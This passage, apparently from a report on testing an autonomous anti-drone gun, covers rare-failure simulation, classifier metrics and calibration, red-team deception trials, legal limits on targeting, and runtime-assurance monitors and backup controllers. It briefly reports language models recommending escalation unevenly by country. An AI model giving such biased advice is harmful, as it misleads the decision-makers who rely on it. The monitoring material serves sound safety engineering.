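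Uneven weights can undo much of this gain. Suppose half of the gun's real failures happen in haze and half in low sun. The testers know about the haze, and their simulator makes haze failures about 2,000 times as common as in real use, but low-sun failures only 20 times as common. Ten per cent of runs still fail, but 99 in 100 of those failures involve haze, and each low-sun failure has about 100 times the weight of a haze failure. By the formula, the testers now need about 25,000 runs.

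Testers who stop after 900 runs have a 41 per cent chance of seeing no low-sun failures. They would then estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 20,000, half the true value, and may not notice the mistake because their calculated relative error would be only about 10 per cent. If one of 90 failures is a low-sun failure, it will carry more than half of the total weight, which should warn them that they need more runs. If the biased simulator never produces low sun, no number of runs will correct the estimate.

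The weights can also be wrong. Suppose haze is four times as common at the base as the weather records suggest. The haze failures should then have four times the weight, and the true failure rate is about 1 in 4,000 instead of the estimated 1 in 10,000. More runs would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it. Small errors also multiply over a long engagement. If the testers overestimate the real probability of a disturbance by 5 per cent at each of 20 steps, the run's weight will be about 2.65 times its correct value.

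### Importance sampling for self-driving cars

In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues used importance sampling to measure the crash rates of self-driving cars (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). They built simulated traffic from recordings of real driving, which gave them the probability of each manoeuvre. The surrounding cars drove normally except at critical moments, when a neural network set the probability that the most dangerous nearby car would do something hostile, such as cut in. The researchers then weighted each crash by how likely the same manoeuvres were in ordinary traffic.

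Training this network was hard because almost none of the data came from moments that could lead to a crash. The researchers therefore removed the uneventful moments and joined up the critical ones. This removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps in a preliminary experiment, where a network's only task was to cause as many crashes as possible. A network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

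On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the simulated car crashed about once in 6.3 million ordinary tests and once in 312 tests in the hostile traffic. Measuring the crash rate to within 30 per cent would have taken 190 million ordinary tests. In the hostile traffic it took 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. By the formula above, about 9,300 would have been enough if every crash had carried the same weight, so the uneven weights increased the number of tests about tenfold. On 25-kilometre trips, testing in the hostile traffic was about 940 times faster than ordinary simulation.

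The researchers also tried a version in which the network generated its own training data as it learned, and this version underestimated the crash rate. They could see the error because they had also run 234 million ordinary tests. A team that uses importance sampling because it can't run enough ordinary simulations won't have such a benchmark. It can still check the method on a more common failure, such as the gun missing a drone, for which it can run enough.

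Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, which means that on average they match those from ordinary simulated traffic. This does not show that the simulated traffic matches traffic on real roads. They varied the other vehicles and the road layout but not the weather, which they said would require more data to add.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to find complex hostile manoeuvres in a range of driving situations. They compared their method with existing ones by how efficiently it found failures and how varied those failures were. This kind of search helps engineers find faults but doesn't give a crash rate. The Department of Defense recommended two methods of this kind, adversarial testing and automated boundary testing, in its guidebook of September 2025.

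### Is the simulator accurate enough?

All these methods find failures of the simulated gun, which may differ from the real one. Before relying on the results, the testers have to validate the simulator, which means showing that it matches reality closely enough for a stated use. One such use might be "to predict, within 25 metres on average, how far away the gun first identifies a single quadcopter in visibility of 2 to 10 kilometres". A simulator that does this well may still be useless for predicting what happens in dense fog or when five drones arrive together. (Whether simulated images are realistic enough to test a classifier is a problem of its own.)

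The best comparison uses paired runs. The testers fly a drone at the real gun, record its path, the wind and the light, and recreate the approach in the simulator. Suppose they do this 20 times and find that the real gun identifies the drone an average of 15 metres later than the simulated one, with a standard deviation of 40 metres in the differences. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average difference runs from −4 to 34 metres.

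The interval includes differences larger than the 25 metres the testers allowed, so they haven't shown that the simulator is accurate enough. They would need about 65 pairs to show this if the average and the spread stayed the same. The interval also includes zero, so a careless analyst might report no significant difference and declare the simulator valid. By that standard, a team could validate almost any simulator by running too few trials. Requiring the whole interval to lie within the allowed difference means the team has to collect enough evidence.

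Pairing saves many live trials because it removes most of the variation between one approach and another. If identification distances have a standard deviation of 150 metres, it would take about 560 live trials to get the same precision from unrelated live and simulated runs as from the 20 pairs.

For results such as whether the gun stopped the drone, the testers can count how often the two runs agree:

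| | Real gun stops the drone | Real gun misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated gun stops it** | 30 | 10 |
| **Simulated gun misses it** | 2 | 8 |

The simulated gun stopped 40 of 50 drones and the real one stopped 32. The evidence for a bias comes from the 12 pairs that disagree. In 10 of them only the simulated gun stopped the drone, and in 2 only the real one did. If the simulator were equally likely to be wrong in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4 per cent of the time, so the simulator is probably too optimistic.

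If the disagreements had split 6 to 6, the overall rates would have matched, but the simulator would still have been wrong about 12 approaches. Some disagreements would be due to chance, because even two identical approaches with the real gun can end differently. The testers can allow for this by running each approach hundreds of times in the simulator and checking whether the real gun succeeds about as often as predicted, overall and separately in haze, in wind and at long range.

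Engineers who adjust the simulator to fit some live trials need other live trials to validate it. They can't validate an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 65 pairs, because the real gun will probably not fail that way even once. But testers can use an unloaded gun on the range to restage the failures that a search has found. If the gun repeats most of them, the simulator probably models their causes correctly. If it repeats none, the engineers may have been fixing faults that exist only in the simulator.

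### Mixing live and simulated trials

Testers can also combine real and simulated parts in the same trial, which the Department of Defense calls live, virtual and constructive testing. In a live part, real people use real equipment. In a virtual part, real people use simulated equipment, and in a constructive part, the computer simulates the people and the equipment.

In a test of the gun, a real supervisor could watch the gun's screen while one real drone and four simulated ones approach. The turret would move and the supervisor would have about four seconds for each drone, but the testers would need to fly only one. They would have to unload the gun, because an order to fire at a simulated drone would otherwise send real rounds into the air.

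This kind of trial can test the firing rules, the turret and the supervisor, but it doesn't show whether the radar and camera would detect the four simulated drones. The simulated data must also arrive with realistic delays. If real radar data arrive half a second late, a drone flying at 30 metres per second will have moved 15 metres by the time its position is displayed, and simulated data that arrive at once would leave out this error.

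Feng and colleagues drove a real Lincoln car on two test tracks, where it reacted to other cars that existed only in a simulator. By combining these trials with importance sampling, they estimated the crash rate to within 30 per cent after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. With ordinary traffic, they would have needed more than 20 million tests on each track. The virtual crashes damaged nothing, but the trials could not test whether the car's sensors would have detected real vehicles.

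### Two accidents with Navy drone boats

Two accidents during US Navy tests off California in 2025 show what can go wrong outside a simulator. On 23 June, support boats were towing several drone boats out of a marina. The drones' engines were in neutral, and their autonomy software was supposed to stay off until they were well out to sea. One drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that a Navy spokesperson said an "inadvertent command" had turned on the engine, but did not answer whether a person or a technical fault had caused the command.

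Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a fuller account, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). According to Manson, safety investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that unlocked the drone's autonomy mode. In that mode, the drone had to stay 80 metres away from all other objects, but it was still tied to the towboat. It sped off, swerved from side to side in front of the towboat and capsized it. The towboat's captain could not take control of the drone. For unclear reasons, it then turned back towards the captain, who was now in the water. Another captain steered his boat between them while a third boat pulled the man out. He was not seriously injured. The drone boats later got a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of which mode they were in.

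In the second accident, in July, a drone boat stalled during a test. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. BlackSea Technologies built one of the boats and its competitor Saronic built the other. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, and its story also ran in Dawn as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a black boat approaching a drifting grey one at high speed and hitting a wave just before the collision.

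An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose software controlled some of the boats. Reuters did not report why the second boat failed to avoid the first, so it is less clear which test would have prevented the July collision than which would have prevented the June accident.

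| Kind of test | Capsizing in June | Collision in July |
|---|---|---|
| Search in a simulator | Could find the danger if the simulator included a towline and accidental commands | Could find a failure to avoid a stalled boat, if the simulator included stalls and lost messages |
| Real control electronics connected to a simulator | Could show that one message from the dock released the lock | Could show what a boat does when its systems stop communicating |
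| Slow live trial with nobody nearby | Could show how the drone behaves on a towline with its autonomy on | Could show whether a boat stops for a drifting object |
| Rehearsal with the usual operators | Could reveal how easily someone sends the wrong command | Could reveal how quickly the crew stops the other boats after a stall |

The June accident supports the main objection to simulation, that a simulator contains only what its designers thought to include. A simulator built to test navigation at sea would probably have no dock, no towline and no operator pressing the wrong button, so even a perfect search of it would have missed this accident.

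Live trials have the opposite weakness. They include everything present on the day but cover very few situations. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) argues that road tests are necessary but don't adequately cover the critical scenarios. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 10 per cent would take a million helicopter passes at the gun, or about 38 years at 20 minutes each. The Navy also discovered its towing problem only through the accident, which could have killed someone if the gun had been loaded.

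Live trials are therefore most valuable early on and where separate systems and people meet, such as the link between the supervisor's console and the gun. Simulation is better for rare combinations of conditions that the designers already understand. Engineers can then use surprises in live trials to improve the simulator. After an accident like the one in June, they can add towlines and accidental commands and search for other dangerous combinations of the two. The gun's testers could do the same with a command that arms the gun while technicians are working in front of it, starting with an empty magazine.

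## Testing target recognition

Staged and simulated attacks can test the perimeter gun's firing rules, but testing whether it can recognise a drone requires recordings of real objects, each labelled with what the object is. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar methods, divides recognition into detection, which finds an object, and classification, which identifies it. The gun can fail to recognise a drone at either step, or mistake something harmless for one.

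### Missed detections, false alarms and precision

Suppose the gun's sensors follow 1,000 objects a day. Each followed object is a track, and 10 of the tracks are hostile. The software flags 95 per cent of the hostile tracks (its detection rate, or recall) and 1 per cent of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). On an average day it therefore flags 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 hostile tracks and 0.01 × 990 = 9.9 harmless ones. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 9.5 out of 19.4, or 49 per cent. About half the flags are wrong because harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones by 99 to 1. If d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the share of tracks that are hostile (the base rate), precision is

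db / [db + f(1 − b)]

Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The software labels 98.96 per cent of tracks correctly, but a program that labelled every track harmless would score 99 per cent. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes the same point with the example of a model that always predicts that no terrorist attack will occur.

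If half the tracks were hostile, the same software would have a precision of 99 per cent. Many test sets are closer to that mix than to an ordinary day at a base. *EGD-YOLO* (2025) describes a benchmark whose colour images contain about 36,000 drones and 30,000 birds. That balance helps developers train a model, but precision measured on the benchmark would be far higher than the gun's precision on an ordinary day.

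The software flags a track when its score exceeds a threshold, so raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. The middle row of this invented example shows the case above.

| Threshold | Hostile tracks flagged, of 10 | Harmless tracks flagged, of 990 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 | 49.5 | 17 per cent |
| Middle | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49 per cent |
| High | 8.0 | 1.0 | 89 per cent |

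The best threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. If a track has probability p of being hostile, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, where F is the cost of flagging something harmless. Ignoring it has an expected cost of pM, where M is the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss, the software should flag only tracks that are at least 95 per cent likely to be hostile. Developers often combine precision and recall into a single number, the F1 score, which treats them as equally important. The Department of Defense tells testers to check that the measures reflect what matters to the system's users.

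Detectors differ widely in how they trade missed targets against false alarms. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained seven detectors on thermal images and compared them at the same score threshold. One missed 42 per cent of drones, and 37 per cent of its detections were false. Another missed 54 per cent, but only 3 per cent of its detections were false. The detector with fewer misses might suit an alarm that a guard checks, but it would be a poor choice for a gun that can fire without human approval.

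Testers also need to know how a supplier measures its false-alarm rate. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) lists one measure that counts false alarms per frame and another that adds up their area in the image. At 25 frames per second, one false alarm per 1,000 frames means 90 false alarms an hour.

### Building a test set

Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing, according to the Department of Defense. If they choose the images at random, nearly identical video frames will end up in both the training and test sets. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) avoided this when they trained a model to find runways in images from landing aircraft. They used images of 22 runways for training, 5 others for validation and 79 more for testing.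 They also checked the original training images against the conditions the system was meant for, and found that only 64 per cent met them.

The gun's testers should hold out recordings from whole days and whole bases for testing. With recordings from six bases, they could hold out everything from two and some days from the other four. The held-out days would show how well the classifier works on a new day at a familiar base, and the held-out bases would show how well it works at a new base.

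A network's accuracy can fall sharply in scenes it was not trained on. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images taken on sandstone and bare soil. It correctly identified the vehicle in 96.8 per cent of held-out images from those scenes, but in only 22.8 per cent of images from a factory, a town and woodland. When Shaya trained and tested a network on the vehicles alone, with the background blanked out, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 per cent, so the background had caused only a small part of the drop. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced these images, reports that the same vehicle seen from the same angle looks clearly different in different scenes.

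Shaya also did the reverse with an older set of images of ten military vehicle types. A network trained on the whole images scored 99.1 per cent. A network trained only on the border left after the vehicle was blanked out still scored 73.3 per cent, when guessing would have scored 10. The gun's testers can run the same check by erasing the drones and birds from their images. If a classifier can still tell which images had drones, perhaps because the supplier filmed all the drones at one airfield, it can get answers in the test set right from the background alone.

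Rare and protected objects need far more test images than their frequency would justify. Two months of recordings might contain 2,000 birds and three medical helicopters, and a classifier that labeled all three helicopters as drones would lose only 0.15 percentage points of accuracy. To claim that it makes this mistake at most once in 100 passes, testers need 299 passes without it, so they have to arrange helicopter flights. They should report results for rare objects separately and, as in stratified sampling, weight them by how often the objects occur when calculating any overall rate. However, adding too many rare objects to the training data can cause false detections. The Department of Defense describes models that report giraffes in pictures without any because giraffes were too common in the training data.

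Synthetic images can fill gaps if testers check them against real ones. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained 50 classifiers on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types, with heavy artificial noise added. On average, the classifiers were right on 94 per cent of the simulated images and 79 per cent of real images of the same vehicles. Without the added noise, accuracy on real images was between 11 and 26 per cent. The 79 per cent figure is probably somewhat high, because the researchers chose the noise level by testing it on some of the real images.

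The Department of Defense suggests comparing the main patterns of variation in the real and synthetic data. A classifier may still rely on a small detail that this comparison misses. The gun's testers should therefore also make synthetic versions of several hundred real images and check whether the classifier makes the same mistakes on each real image and its synthetic version. Only real images should count towards the required failure rate.

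### When conditions change

Distribution shift can come from the weather, the background, the camera or the target. The best of the seven detectors that Lenhard and colleagues tested still missed more than 40 per cent of drones, and the misses were concentrated in certain conditions. These are the results for the detector with the fewest false detections:

| Condition | Drones missed |
|---|---|
| Water in the background | 12 per cent |
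| Sky | 22 per cent |
| Mountains | 51 per cent |
| Jungle | 58 per cent |
| Buildings | 64 per cent |
| Urban areas | 68 per cent |
| Drone about as warm as its surroundings | 65 per cent |
| Drone smaller than about 8 by 8 pixels | 71 per cent |

A base that tested its gun only against drones in open sky would learn little about how the gun would perform against a drone flying low over a town. The detector also repeatedly mistook aircraft for drones, the mistake the gun's requirement is meant to prevent.

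These figures are for single frames, and a gun's sensor would have each drone in view for several seconds. If misses were independent, a detector that misses 54 per cent of the time would miss ten frames in a row only about once in 500 attempts. But the misses clustered where drones appeared against vegetation and buildings, so a drone could stay undetected for much of its approach. The researchers also used public data with some faulty labels, and a military supplier with better data might get more accurate results.

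Changing the camera can matter as much as changing the site. Lenhard and colleagues trained one detector on images from each of two thermal cameras that had filmed the same flights. They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines misses and false alarms across all thresholds. On images from the higher-resolution camera, the detector trained on that camera's images scored 0.69 and the other detector scored 0.46. In another case, a detector lost a still-visible drone when the camera apparently adjusted its contrast automatically.

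Accuracy also depends on the viewing angle. With the amount of training data held constant, Shaya found an average accuracy of 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. The results were worse when only some vehicle types lacked training images from the test angle. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on those types fell from 22 to 9 per cent, and the network mislabelled almost 90 per cent of their images as a type that did have training images from that angle.

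This could make the gun dangerous. If the supplier has photographed drones from below but helicopters only from the side, the classifier may label a helicopter overhead as a drone. As a simple precaution, Shaya suggests referring an image to a person when its angle is far from the angles of all the training images of a candidate type.

### Whether the scores mean what they say

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that, for example, it correctly labels 80 per cent of the objects to which it gives a score of 0.8. The cost rule for choosing a threshold works only with calibrated scores, because it uses them as probabilities.

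To measure calibration, testers group the results by score and compare each group's average score with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. Suppose a classifier gives 800 objects an average score of 0.99 and labels 98 per cent of them correctly, and gives another 200 an average score of 0.90 and labels 75 per cent correctly. The error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.038. Despite this small average error, a gun with a threshold of 0.85 would act on all 200 objects in the second group, 50 of which are mislabelled.

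Calibration also depends on the base rate. If a score of 0.93 is correct in a test set where half the objects are drones, the odds that an object with that score is a drone are about 13 to 1. Where harmless objects outnumber drones by 99 to 1, the odds fall to about 0.13 to 1, so an object with the same score has only a 12 per cent chance of being a drone unless engineers adjust the scores.

A model that is well calibrated in clear conditions may be poorly calibrated in bad ones. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on satellite and aerial images in *Beyond Accuracy*. On clean images, average accuracy was 84 per cent and the calibration error was about 0.04. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, accuracy fell to 15 per cent and the calibration error rose to between 0.32 and 0.82, depending on the model. Nearly all the models became overconfident.

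The usual remedies did not solve this. Neither temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's scores by a single factor fitted on clean images, nor averaging five classifiers made up for the damage. A third method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Letting the models decline their least confident answers didn't help enough either, because they were often confident when wrong. The clouds were artificial and the tasks had nothing to do with drones, so the exact figures don't apply to the gun. Its testers should still measure calibration separately in fog, haze and rain.

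Even perfect recalibration of a detector's confidence scores would not restore lost accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an experiment in which recalibration improved the scores in fog, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. The paper also notes that a threshold set on familiar data doesn't guarantee any particular miss rate after conditions change.

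Testers also have to define a correct detection. Researchers usually count a detection as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half the total area the two cover. Zhang and Su (2026) show in *Correctness Metric Matters* that this is too strict for tiny targets. If the target is 4 pixels wide and 12 high, and the predicted box is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically, the shared area is only 30% of the total. Training a model to lower its confidence in such detections made its calibration worse. For the gun, it would be better to count a detection as correct if its position is accurate enough to aim the turret.

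### Recognising unfamiliar objects

A classifier trained only on drones, birds and crewed aircraft may label a weather balloon a drone. Engineers try to prevent this with a detector that flags images unlike the training data. One kind uses the list of numbers by which the classifier internally represents each image. It measures the distance from the new image's list to the nearest training image's list, and flags the new image if that distance is greater than it is for, say, 99 per cent of familiar images.

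Rainey and colleagues, who work for the US Navy, the Air Force and a contractor, found that detecting unfamiliar images is a poor way to detect a classifier's mistakes. For one of their classifiers, the detector flagged 92 per cent of the simulated images without added noise, but the classifier identified 92 per cent of the flagged images correctly. On real images, the detector flagged 128 of the classifier's 271 mistakes and 280 of its 1,074 correct answers. A gun that held fire whenever the detector flagged an image would still have acted on more than half of the mistakes.

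Dario and colleagues also note that models can fail on familiar inputs and succeed on unfamiliar ones. If a detector uses a model's internal data or outputs, they recommend judging it by whether it catches the model's mistakes. For the gun, testers should report the share of the classifier's errors that the detector catches and the share of correct answers that it rejects.

New types of drone are particularly hard to recognise. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, simulated the radar signals that spinning rotors produce. Their best classifier identified known types correctly 91 per cent of the time. They then measured how often each of four methods rated a randomly chosen unseen drone as less familiar than a randomly chosen known object. Guessing would score 0.5, and the methods scored between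 0.45 and 0.56. When the only unseen type was a racing drone, their own method scored 0.25, so it usually rated the racing drone as more familiar than the known types. The paper emphasises that the method can sort unseen drones into separate types, but this is of little use in a gun system that can't first detect that the drones are new.

Results on ordinary photographs are better but still imperfect. On the same scale, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists average scores between 0.67 and 0.87 for ten established methods. The gun's testers should leave several drone types and several harmless objects out of training and measure how often the detector flags each one as unfamiliar.

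### Testing against deception

An enemy can hide a drone, change how it looks, or send decoys to draw fire. People with no technical knowledge can do this well. In his book *Four Battlegrounds*, the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre describes a robot from DARPA's Squad X programme that was meant to detect people. Business Insider reports that the team trained it with Marines for six days, and that eight of them then tried to reach it undetected in the middle of a traffic circle. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind fir branches. The robot detected none of them, according to Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes*.

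It was one game with one early system, so it gives no failure rate. But the Marines had presumably walked normally during the six days of training, so a test set drawn from those days would have contained no somersaults or cardboard boxes.

The gun's test programme should therefore include a team of soldiers and engineers whose job is to fool it. The team should have time to watch how the gun reacts, and should try to deceive the whole system, because a disguise that works on the camera may not work on the radar. Testers should record how long each successful trick took to find and what it cost. They should measure false alarms as well as missed targets, since an enemy could try to make the gun fire at something harmless or waste its ammunition.

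Once engineers have retrained the classifier on the tricks that fooled it, repeating those tricks shows only whether it has learned them. Testers should keep some kinds of deception secret from the developers, for the same reason that they hold out whole sites. Having a new team devise new tricks is an even better test.

### What recognition cannot decide

The example of 1,000 daily tracks assumed that the software could recognise hostile objects, but the gun's classifier recognises drones, whether or not they are hostile. If 15 drones cross the sector each day and only 10 are hostile, a classifier that recognises drones perfectly will still flag five harmless ones, which might belong to a news crew or a friendly unit. Images may not show who owns a drone or what the owner intends.

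The problem is more serious for weapons that target people. Under the law of armed conflict, a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is protected from attack, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A classifier may recognise a uniform, a rifle or raised hands, but whether the person can lawfully be attacked can depend on what happened a minute earlier or what the person is trying to do.

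Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, proposes testing whether systems can distinguish military targets from civilians in thousands of ambiguous scenarios. One example is a convoy of identical pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. Callahan works at Scale AI, a company that builds such tests.

Testing a system on thousands of scenarios can't make up for information that its sensors don't collect. Suppose 30 per cent of the trucks carry fighters and look the same as the civilian ones. A classifier that labels every truck civilian will be right 70 per cent of the time, and no classifier can do better from the images alone. One that scores 90 per cent has probably learned to use a clue that the scenario's designers left in by accident. A more useful test would check whether the system refers such cases to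 a person, and would count any confident answer as a mistake. It should also include clear cases, so that a system can't pass by referring everything.

Proportionality is harder to test. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Callahan accepts that a simple accuracy score can't measure this, and proposes simulated problems that test whether an AI system suggests less harmful options, such as a smaller bomb or a different angle of attack. Testers can check that, and also whether the system's estimate of civilian casualties is reasonable. Whether those casualties would be excessive depends on how much the target matters at that moment, and as with the choice between defending the fuel store and the barracks, there may be no agreed answer to score against. (Adding a monitor doesn't supply the missing judgement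 either.)

Such scenarios are better at exposing bad reasoning than at proving good judgement. Callahan describes a study by Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies in which language models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China, Russia or India. Testers could change a detail that should make no difference, such as the name of a village, and see whether the recommendation changes. A change would reveal a fault, but a system that passes may still be consistently wrong about how much harm is too much.

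## Limiting behaviour with monitors and backup controllers

The gun's classifier will still make mistakes, however carefully testers choose their images. Engineers can limit the harm by adding parts that don't depend on the classifier. For example, a switch on the turret could cut the firing circuit whenever the barrel points outside the approved sector. The gun then can't fire at the barracks behind it, even if the classifier mistakes them for a drone. Testers can check the switch without using any drone images.

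The general approach, runtime assurance, uses a monitor to watch an untrusted controller and switch to a trusted backup before the system crosses a limit. Its supporters argue that hard limits can make much of the effort to perfect the algorithm unnecessary.

### The argument for architectural bounds

The argument rests on three premises:

1. Engineers can specify the states that the system must never enter.
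2. A monitor can see the system approaching such a state while there is still time to prevent it.
3. From that moment on, a verified backup controller can always keep the system out.

If all three are true, the system stays out of the forbidden states whatever the algorithm does, so testers can concentrate on the monitor and the backup, which are much smaller and simpler.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) makes the strongest form of the argument, claiming that a properly assured mechanism "guarantees safety for the entire system, and for all time", whichever controller it supervises. Verifying safety gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the work when they change the controller. That would save a great deal of testing for a gun whose supplier retrains its classifier every few months.

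However, the guarantee is a theorem about a mathematical model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it is invalid if the real system differs significantly from the model. They also say that runtime assurance should add to people's confidence in a system, but that people still need some confidence in the controller itself.

Other sources make more limited claims for these methods. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes letting a learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its safety hold, because realistic learned systems still cannot be completely verified. The Department of Defense recommends runtime assurance largely as a way to make tests safer. It describes a deterministic "wrapper" that lets testers try risky behaviour with any algorithm that fits the interface.

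Under US policy, lawyers who review a new weapon need to know whether it will behave predictably. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) argues that runtime assurance is a concrete technical way to meet this need, because it keeps the software within validated limits. It acknowledges that such features don't settle how much control people should have, and that operators may still rely too heavily on an AI's recommendations.

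### The Simplex architecture

*GURU* (2026) credits the basic design, Simplex, to work Sha published in 2001. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while the machines were running.

Simplex has a high-performance controller that engineers do not fully trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In the perimeter gun, the high-performance controller would be the aiming software, which swings the turret quickly from one drone to the next. The safe controller would only brake the turret and cut the firing circuit. It would never stop a drone, but engineers could analyse everything it does.

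Some designers don't require a verified backup. In a variant that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the backup proposes an escape manoeuvre, and the monitor simulates it and accepts it only if it is safe. If the backup later fails to find a new escape, the system follows the last one the monitor accepted. This allows the backup to be a neural network, but the monitor's simulation has to be right.

### When the backup must take over

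A system can obey every rule now and still be certain to break one soon. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't crashed yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the system can keep obeying the rules. The safe set is also the recoverable set, and the backup must take over before the system leaves it.

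For the gun, suppose the barrel must never point outside the sector while the gun is armed. The turret is turning towards the edge at ω degrees per second, with d degrees left, and its brake can slow it by a = 200 degrees per second every second. It needs ω²/(2a) degrees to stop, so it is recoverable if

h = 2ad − ω² ≥ 0

The highest safe speed is therefore √(2ad). That is 80 degrees per second when the barrel is 16 degrees from the edge, 60 at 9 degrees, 40 at 4 degrees and 20 at 1 degree. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same rule for a spacecraft approaching an obstacle.

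At each check, the monitor can calculate whether the turret would stop inside the sector if it obeyed the aiming software until the next chance to intervene and then braked as hard as possible. If it would, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, the backup controller brakes the turret.

Delay greatly increases the angle the turret needs to stop. Suppose 0.1 seconds can pass between a check and the brake taking hold, and the aiming software accelerates the turret towards the edge of the sector at 200 degrees per second squared during that time. A turret that started at 60 degrees per second covers 7 degrees, reaches 80 degrees per second, and needs another 16 degrees to stop. The total is 23 degrees, compared with 9 without the delay. If the delay is really 0.15 seconds, the turret needs 31.5 degrees, and a monitor designed for 0.1 seconds could let the barrel swing 8.5 degrees outside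 the sector.

Engineers must also decide when the backup controller returns control. An unlatched design returns it as soon as the turret is safe again. If the aiming software is still directing the turret to follow a drone past the edge, control may then switch back and forth many times a second, which wears out the brake. A latched design avoids this by keeping the backup in control until some condition is met, such as the supervisor pressing a button, but the gun can't fire in the meantime.

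### Slowing down gradually

Simplex leaves the controller alone until the last moment and then overrides it completely. A control barrier function tightens the limit gradually. It uses the same quantity h, which is zero at the edge of the safe set, and requires that h never fall too quickly:

dh/dt ≥ −kh

The engineers choose the constant k. Deep inside the safe set h is large, so almost any command satisfies the condition. At the edge h is zero and may not fall at all. If u is the acceleration towards the edge of the sector, the condition for the turret becomes

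u ≤ k(2ad − ω²)/(2ω) − a

With k = 4 per second and the turret turning at 60 degrees per second, ignoring delay, this gives the following limits.

| Degrees left before the edge | What the aiming software may do |
|---|---|
| 39 or more | Anything, including full acceleration at 200 |
| 24 | Hold its speed, but not accelerate |
| 16.5 | Brake at 100 or harder |
| 9 | Brake at the full 200 |

When the aiming software commands more than the limit allows, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted command. Full braking always satisfies the condition while h is positive or zero, so the filter always has a safe command available. With a larger k, the turret keeps its speed for longer and then brakes more abruptly.

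Hobbs and colleagues write that these filters intervene smoothly, whereas switching can cause chattering, the rapid flipping between commands. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, attribute chattering to the filters instead. They see the main weakness of Simplex as the limited region in which engineers can certify the backup, so they enlarge it by switching between several backups. Their physical robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and the design also protected a controller trained by imitation. Chattering evidently depends on the implementation, so the gun's testers should measure it on the gun.

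### Geofences, time limits and interlocks

ASTM F3269 is a standard for runtime assurance in uncrewed aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues report that the first edition built on Simplex and allowed several backups side by side, such as separate ones for avoiding other aircraft, the ground and no-fly zones. A second edition allowed other kinds of filter. According to the Lieber Institute, companies that write software for autonomous combat aircraft now build in runtime assurance that follows F3269-21.

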